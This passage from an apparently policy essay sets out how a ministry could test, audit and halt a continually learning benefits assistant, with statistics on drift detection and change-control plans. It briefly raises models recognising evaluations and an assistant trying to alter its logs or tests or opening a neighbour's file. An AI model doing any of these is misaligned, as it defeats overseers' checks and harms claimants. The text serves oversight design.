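Even with a gate, small losses add up if the ministry compares each version only with the previous one. If each update lowers accuracy by 0.2 points and the gate rejects only losses of more than 2 points, the first 50 updates all pass and the assistant loses 10 points. If the ministry compared each version with the reference version instead, and measured accuracy precisely enough, the gate would reject the eleventh update.

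Drug researchers call this kind of decline "bio-creep". Feng, Emerson and Simon simulated it for diagnostic software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019). They measured the share of sick patients the software detected and the share of healthy ones it cleared. An update was acceptable if one measure improved and the other fell by no more than 5 points. Each update by the simulated manufacturer made one measure 2.5 points worse and the other 1.25 points better, alternating which one got worse. Every update was acceptable compared with the last approved version, but both measures ended well below where they started.

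A fixed reference can fail too if it is the only comparison. In another simulation, the software first improved, then alternated between getting worse and getting better. Comparing each update only with the original version worked about as badly as approving everything, because an update could lose most of the earlier gains and still beat the original. The policies that controlled the decline required each update to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far. The ministry should therefore keep all its approved versions as well as the reference.

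These policies assume that the standard of quality stays much the same, but parliament may revise the assistant's target. *SGM* requires a separate justification for any change to what the test measures, and approvals under the old rule don't carry over. After a revision, the ministry would need new approved answers and a new reference version for the parts of the page that changed.

### A procedure for the benefits office

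If the ministry collects the assistant's proposed changes into one update a month, it could check each update as follows:

1. Stop the learning, and make a complete copy of the updated assistant.
2. Give the copy, the reference version and all approved versions the same cases. Some are claims that the law settles, some are open claims that residents have judged, and some are pairs of claims that differ only in the applicant's name or language.
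3. Let the copy handle invented claims in a sealed duplicate of the office's computer systems, and record which files it opens, what it stores and which payments it changes.
4. Have an outside body test it on hidden cases and report only a pass or a failure.
5. Release a version that passes to a small random share of residents, and then to everyone.
6. Each month, have caseworkers decide 300 recent real claims without seeing the assistant's decisions, and compare the results.
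7. Once a year, ask a new sample of residents to judge the open claims.

Das and colleagues also stopped the learning before their safety tests. They never showed the agents their safety scores, because that feedback could have changed the behaviour they wanted to measure.

Testing every version on the same cases makes it easier to tell a real decline from chance. Suppose the reference version decides 280 of 300 cases correctly and the updated assistant 270. If the ministry had used different cases for each version, and the two were equally accurate, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur about 7 per cent of the time. With the same cases, officials can compare the versions case by case. Suppose the versions differed on 20 cases and the update was worse on 15 of them. If the update were no worse overall, it would do worse on 15 or more of those 20 only about 2 per cent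 of the time.

Detecting a small rise in errors requires a large test. To have an 80 per cent chance of noticing that errors have risen from 5 to 7 per cent, the ministry would need about 1,700 cases for each version if it used separate samples. A test of that size is easy to run for claims that the law settles, because a program can mark the answers. For claims that people have to judge, the ministry may have to combine several months' results. It can also measure how far the system has moved on a single topic between the reference version and the latest one, for example with Bhatia and colleagues' drift magnitude.

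The record of actions in step 3 matters because a letter can be courteous and correct even if the assistant breached a neighbour's privacy by opening their file to write it.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models often can. It is less clear whether this changes their behaviour, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence on both sides. The caseworkers' monthly review is the best protection because it covers claims the assistant decided as part of its normal work. Reviewing 300 claims at 20 minutes each takes 100 hours. If the caseworkers disagree with six of the 300 decisions, the disagreement rate for all claims is probably between 0.7 and 4.3 per cent.

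#### Telling drift from value change

The yearly survey allows the ministry to compare both the assistant and the residents with the answers on which parliament based the target.

| Assistant's decisions | Residents' judgements | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | The assistant is still on target | Continue |
| Changed | Unchanged | Drift | Undo the change that caused it |
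| Unchanged | Changed | Value change | Report it to parliament |
| Changed | Changed | Drift and value change, perhaps with one causing the other | Stop learning, and look at residents whose letters come from caseworkers |

The last row is the easiest to misread, because the assistant and the residents may have moved in the same direction and still agree. A test that compared only those two would not detect that the assistant had moved away from its target without any decision by parliament.

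The survey also produces false alarms. If the ministry asks about 200 claims and tests each for a change at the 5 per cent level, about ten will seem to have changed even if nobody's values have. Officials should look for a shift across many related claims, or ask again about the ones that seem to have changed.

#### Who does the checking

The ministry and its supplier can run the routine tests, but both have reasons to want the system to pass. An audit office that reports to parliament should therefore hold the hidden test cases, and a statistics office should run the survey with human interviewers. Groups whose problems may not show up in an average, such as speakers of the minority language and foreign residents, should be able to submit their own test cases.

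If auditors report only a pass or a failure, the test cases stay hidden, but developers have to guess what went wrong. The auditors could publish the cases behind a failure and replace them with new ones. Each failure would then use up some test cases, giving the audit office a reason to keep writing more.

Medical regulators have faced a similar decision, which *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* calls "the update problem". They can approve only the version they examined, which prevents learning, or approve a system that may develop new faults later. The FDA responded by asking manufacturers to submit a protocol for handling changes in advance. These protocols are now called predetermined change control plans, and *Predetermined Change Control Plans* proposes principles for them. Parliament's auditors could approve such a plan for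 the assistant. It would list what may change, which tests apply and how much change the tests allow. The ministry could then release any update that met the plan, but would need new approval for any other update.

#### What triggers a halt

Some failures should stop the assistant after a single confirmed case. They include breaching the human-rights floor, disclosing someone's diagnosis to an outsider, and trying to alter the logs or the tests. Sahoo and colleagues likewise gave broken rules priority over their other stopping conditions.

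A poor score is weaker evidence, so it should first lead to a second test on fresh cases. If each test has a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, a sound update fails both only 0.25 per cent of the time. The probability of wrongly rejecting at least one of 100 sound updates then falls from 99 to 22 per cent. But if the ministry rejected only updates that failed twice, it would catch 64 per cent of harmful updates, compared with 80 per cent for a single test. The update should stay out of use until the second test is complete, and a narrow pass after an initial failure should lead to a third test. Waiting does little harm, because residents still have the previous version.

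After release, the ministry should investigate if courts overturn more decisions, more people abandon their claims, or caseworkers disagree with the assistant more often than the plan allows. It should also act before the assistant reaches the limit on how far it may move from the reference version. If that limit is 5 points, the ministry could stop all further learning once it confirms a movement of 3 points, while officials look for the cause.

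Halting the system should not leave residents without a service. The last version that passed every test takes over, caseworkers handle the disputed kinds of claim, and the suspect version stays in storage for investigation. Officials then have to reopen the decisions the suspect version made since its last clean test. If there are 40,000, they can't review them all at once, so they should start with the refusals and stopped payments, where a mistake may have left a family without money for rent.
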